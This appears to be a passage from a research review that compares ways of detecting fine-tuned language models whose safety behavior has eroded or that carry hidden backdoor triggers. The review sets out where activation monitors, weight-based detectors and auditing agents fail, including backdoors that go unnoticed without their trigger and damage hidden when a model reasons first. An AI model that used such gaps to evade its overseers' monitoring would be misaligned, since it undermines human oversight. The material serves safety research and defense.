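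The result for the LoRA updates is the most relevant to a weight monitor. A monitor that measured the size of the update layer by layer missed about a sixth of the dangerous checkpoints, while one that measured only its total size missed half. The layer-by-layer sizes are therefore useful even without the update's direction. Nghiem and colleagues didn't test a monitor that used both size and direction.

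The monitor rarely gave an early warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm before the rate of misaligned answers passed 6%. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. Testing the model's behavior at every checkpoint would have caught the problem about as early.

The monitor takes less work per checkpoint than a behavioral evaluation, since it only reads activations and doesn't need GPT-4o to grade answers. But calibrating it took 12 training runs per model with 13 checkpoints each, or 156 behavioral evaluations per model. With the same number of evaluations, a company could test every checkpoint of its next 12 runs, so the monitor saves work only after that.

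It is also unclear how well the monitor detects a loss of refusals. Nghiem and colleagues labeled a checkpoint dangerous if the model gave too many misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and they left refusals out of the calculation. A checkpoint whose refusals weakened during math training could therefore be labeled safe. The monitor's results matched 96.4% of the labels from a broader 140-prompt safety test that included harmlessness, so it may detect some of this loss.

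The 12 safe runs in the main test all used a single dataset of number sequences, and the monitor raised no alarm in any of them. A detector that wrongly flags 22% of safe runs would still raise no alarm in 12 safe runs about 5% of the time. The matched runs on extreme sports advice are a more convincing test. In those runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

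### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The monitor depends on having enough dangerous examples in its calibration set. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all three datasets of harmful advice from an expanded calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme sports data, it missed 68.0%.

The monitor doesn't always transfer to a new model either. After calibration on the four smaller models, it worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, but missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. Recalibrating it on that model's runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, even after recalibration. This matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model that somebody else has modified, because that model may already be misaligned.

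Kaplan used the published code of Nghiem and colleagues to read the seven traits in models he had fine-tuned on medical advice. Training Qwen3.5-9B on correct advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as switching from correct to harmful advice did. Yet the model trained on correct advice didn't seek more power in behavioral tests. Kaplan used the separate trait readings and not the random forest, so his result doesn't give a false alarm rate for the full monitor. It is still another reason to compare readings with those from harmless runs.

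Kaplan also found that repeating a fine-tuning run with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20% of the full effect of harmful data, while choosing different test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. Error bars that account only for the choice of prompts therefore make the readings look far more precise than they are.

Fine-tuning can also impair monitors that read activations while a model is in use. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fine-tuning substantially degraded between 43% and 54% of monitor-layer combinations and made about one in seven unusable. The information the monitors needed was usually still in the activations, but the old monitors no longer read it correctly. A company that relies on such a monitor should recheck it after fine-tuning, even if the model still seems to refuse requests as it did before.

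### Separation and distance

The arrangement of activations might also reveal damage. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen requests for harmful content before they reach another model. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples and compared the activations before and after. One of their measures is a separation score, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts divided by the spread within each group. They conclude that measures of this kind predict safety more reliably than how far the activations moved.

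Three models are too few to establish that, and one of them, WildGuard, is a counterexample. Its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, but its separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Its activations also moved less than those of the other two models, so a monitor tracking either quantity would probably have missed the damage.

The clearest collapse was in Granite Guardian, where the separation score fell to zero and the refusal rate from 85% to 0%. But the model didn't comply with any of the harmful requests either, and all its responses were off-topic or incoherent. This looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of safety behavior alone.

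Hossain and colleagues measured refusals with just 20 harmful prompts and a keyword search. This test revealed the damage in both models, including the one where the separation score failed.

### Weight differences and training objectives

A weight detector doesn't have to run the model at all. Kaplan cites preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger (2026) that emergent misalignment is detectable directly in the weights. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait, such as being evil, and another to show its opposite, then subtract the weights:

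w = θ₊ − θ₋

This should cancel much of what the two runs have in common, such as answer style, which could have affected the danger directions of Wang and colleagues. The test for a new fine-tuning run is the cosine between its drift and w. With a few exceptions, the cosine was higher for datasets that cause emergent misalignment than for control datasets.

The method requires two extra training runs per trait, but no questions that provoke bad behavior. That would be an advantage over a refusal test if the bad behavior were hard to provoke. Like the Overlap Score, the method has so far been used only to compare finished runs, and Fierro and Roger are unsure how useful a single, possibly unreliable number would be in practice.

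Paul reports much stronger results using the singular values and vectors of LoRA updates to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. His "healthy" adapters came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers. Most of the drifted adapters came from DPO with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to favor either harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier correctly labeled all 11 test adapters as healthy or drifted.

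But the classifier may have learned to recognize the training method, since none of the healthy adapters came from DPO. A better control would be DPO with unreversed preferences. Paul's comparison of the two kinds of reversed preferences avoids this problem, because both used DPO with the same settings. The classifier also separated those two perfectly, but the test included only five adapters.

The most informative features were the cosines between an adapter's leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. Their weight in the classifier was about 30 times that of the update's size. This supports using reference directions, at least for identifying what kind of training a model has had.

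The classifier failed on adapters that Paul had made without training, by writing activation directions into the LoRA matrices. It scored every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. These adapters also reduced the model's output to gibberish, so they may not be a fair test, but a detector that scores broken models as healthy needs to be recalibrated for each training method.

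Predicting harm is a different task from identifying the training objective. The average attack success rate was 11.2% for healthy adapters, 26.6% for those trained with DPO to prefer harmful answers and 15.3% for those trained with DPO to prefer unhelpful ones, but the classifier labeled both DPO groups as drifted with almost equal confidence. Across 24 adapters, its score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the attack success rate, though Paul acknowledges that the correlation mostly reflects the gap between healthy and drifted adapters.

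Within the group trained to prefer harmful answers, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the attack success rate. The number of training steps had nearly the same correlation, 0.986, so update size may simply have reflected how long the training lasted. Paul still had to test the adapters' responses to harmful requests to find out which ones would do harm.

### Hidden triggers

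A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The strongest argument for inspecting the weights is that a refusal test can't detect a backdoor unless the test includes its trigger.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) screen adapters for backdoors without running them. They compute five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including its largest singular value, its total size and how concentrated its singular values are. A classifier combines the 20 numbers. An earlier version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, used 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and reported 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives. The revised version covers three model families, with 500 adapters each for calibration and 100 others for testing, and its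 classifier made no errors.

Each test set contained only 50 clean adapters, so these results are compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 6%. At that rate, most alarms could be false on a public site where few adapters have backdoors. The clean test adapters also came from four datasets that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had used for calibration, so it is unknown how the detector would classify an adapter for an unfamiliar task. The size of the update was the weakest of the five statistics in every model family.

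*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that the AUC of a weight statistic fell from 1.00 on one model to 0.65 on a larger one, while a behavioral detector transferred without recalibration.

WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), uses both weights and activations. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the 20 leading output directions of the difference for two matrices in every layer. While the model is in use, WeightWatch records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any input whose cosine similarity falls outside the range seen so far.

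This rule limits false alarms whatever the shape of the distribution. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new maximum for a given direction is at most about 1/n, and the same is true of the minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets several records at once.

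Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine combinations of training method and backdoor type. It flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts in eight combinations and 67% in the ninth, with false alarm rates below 1% on ordinary conversations. On five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, it caught at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts. A simpler detector that used only the size of the activation difference caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

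The WeightWatch paper doesn't test whether the method detects a general loss of refusals, and there is reason to doubt that it would. WeightWatch looks for inputs that are unusual compared with ordinary traffic. If a model answers all harmful requests and some of them are already in that traffic, they would help define the normal range, so similar requests might not stand out. A refusal test would reveal the loss much more directly.

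Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study what instruction training had changed in three public models. They ran a million conversations through each model, and GPT-5.1 summarized the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, 5.5% of the summaries mentioned refusals and 47.1% contained the word "multilingual", so most of these directions probably have little to do with safety.

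### Damage that refusal tests miss

Behavioral tests can also look for problems other than lost refusals. *Emergent Misalignment* reports testing every checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it trained on medical or math data with varying amounts of misaligned content. In the medical runs, the model began to hallucinate about 18 to 22 checkpoints before it gave malicious answers, a much longer warning than the trait monitor gave. In the math runs, however, hallucinations increased but no malicious behavior followed, so using them to predict malice would have produced a false alarm. A rise in hallucinations may still be a good reason to stop a run.

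The settings of a behavioral test can hide damage. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. He used questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources or influence that its task didn't require. The table compares models trained partly on harmful medical advice with one trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
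|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

When 75% of the fine-tuning data was harmful advice, the model seemed almost unaffected if it could reason first, though its activations had already moved most of the way. An activation monitor would have helped detect damage that a test with reasoning on mostly missed. But a test with reasoning off revealed the same damage without access to the activations.

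The same precaution probably matters for refusals. After training on correct medical advice alone, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 points with reasoning off and by 9 points with reasoning on, the latter within the noise. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering, fell by 19 points. These comparisons were exploratory, but they concern the kind of accidental loss of safety behavior that a refusal test should catch.

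### Auditing agents

The most flexible behavioral check is an AI agent that investigates a fine-tuned model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could question both versions, run a set of 330 harmful requests and adapt its tests to what it found. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of 13 fine-tunes, eight deliberately harmful and five benign.

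With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. It detected 19.4% with only the harmful requests and 23.1% with only the training data, so looking at the data and then adapting the questions helped considerably.

These rates are unstable because a 1% false-positive rate amounts to one benign audit. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false positives, detection with all the tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Combining audits made the results more stable. In a version with fewer tools, a final auditor that reviewed ten earlier audits detected 49.4% of the harmful cases without a false positive, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

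Some of the false positives may have been correct detections of accidental safety loss. The benign datasets included Alpaca, and the agent sometimes found that a benign fine-tune had slightly weakened a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues counted these cases as errors because they were looking for harmful intent.

Users who set out to avoid detection are a harder case than accidental erosion for all of these methods.

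### What each detector adds

The table compares the detectors with a small refusal test. The error rates come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

| Detector | When it runs | Misses | False alarms | Advantage over a refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait monitor (Nghiem and colleagues) | Every 10 training steps | 1.8% of checkpoints | 2.0% of checkpoints | Covers misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
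| Separation of activations (Hossain and colleagues) | Before and after training | 1 of 3 models | Not measured | None shown |
| Weight arithmetic (Fierro and Roger) | After training | No rate available | No rate available | Needs no test questions |
| LoRA fingerprints (Paul) | After training | None on 11 test adapters, total failure on a new method | None on the same 11 | Suggests what kind of training took place |
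| Backdoor screening (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Before an adapter is in use | 0 of 50 per model family | 0 of 50 per model family | Finds hidden triggers without running the model |
| WeightWatch (Zhong and Raghunathan) | While the model is in use | 0% to 33% of triggered responses | Under 1% | Finds hidden triggers when someone uses them |
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | After training | 43.8% of harmful audits | 1% of benign audits | Adapts its questions to the training data |

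None of these results shows that reading weights or activations catches accidental erosion of safety behavior better than a refusal test does. Nghiem and colleagues could make the comparison fairly easily with the 468 checkpoints from their main test. They would need to measure refusals at each checkpoint, then compare a 35-request refusal test with the trait monitor and with a signed projection of the LoRA weights. They would also need fine-tuning runs on ordinary data such as Alpaca and Dolly.
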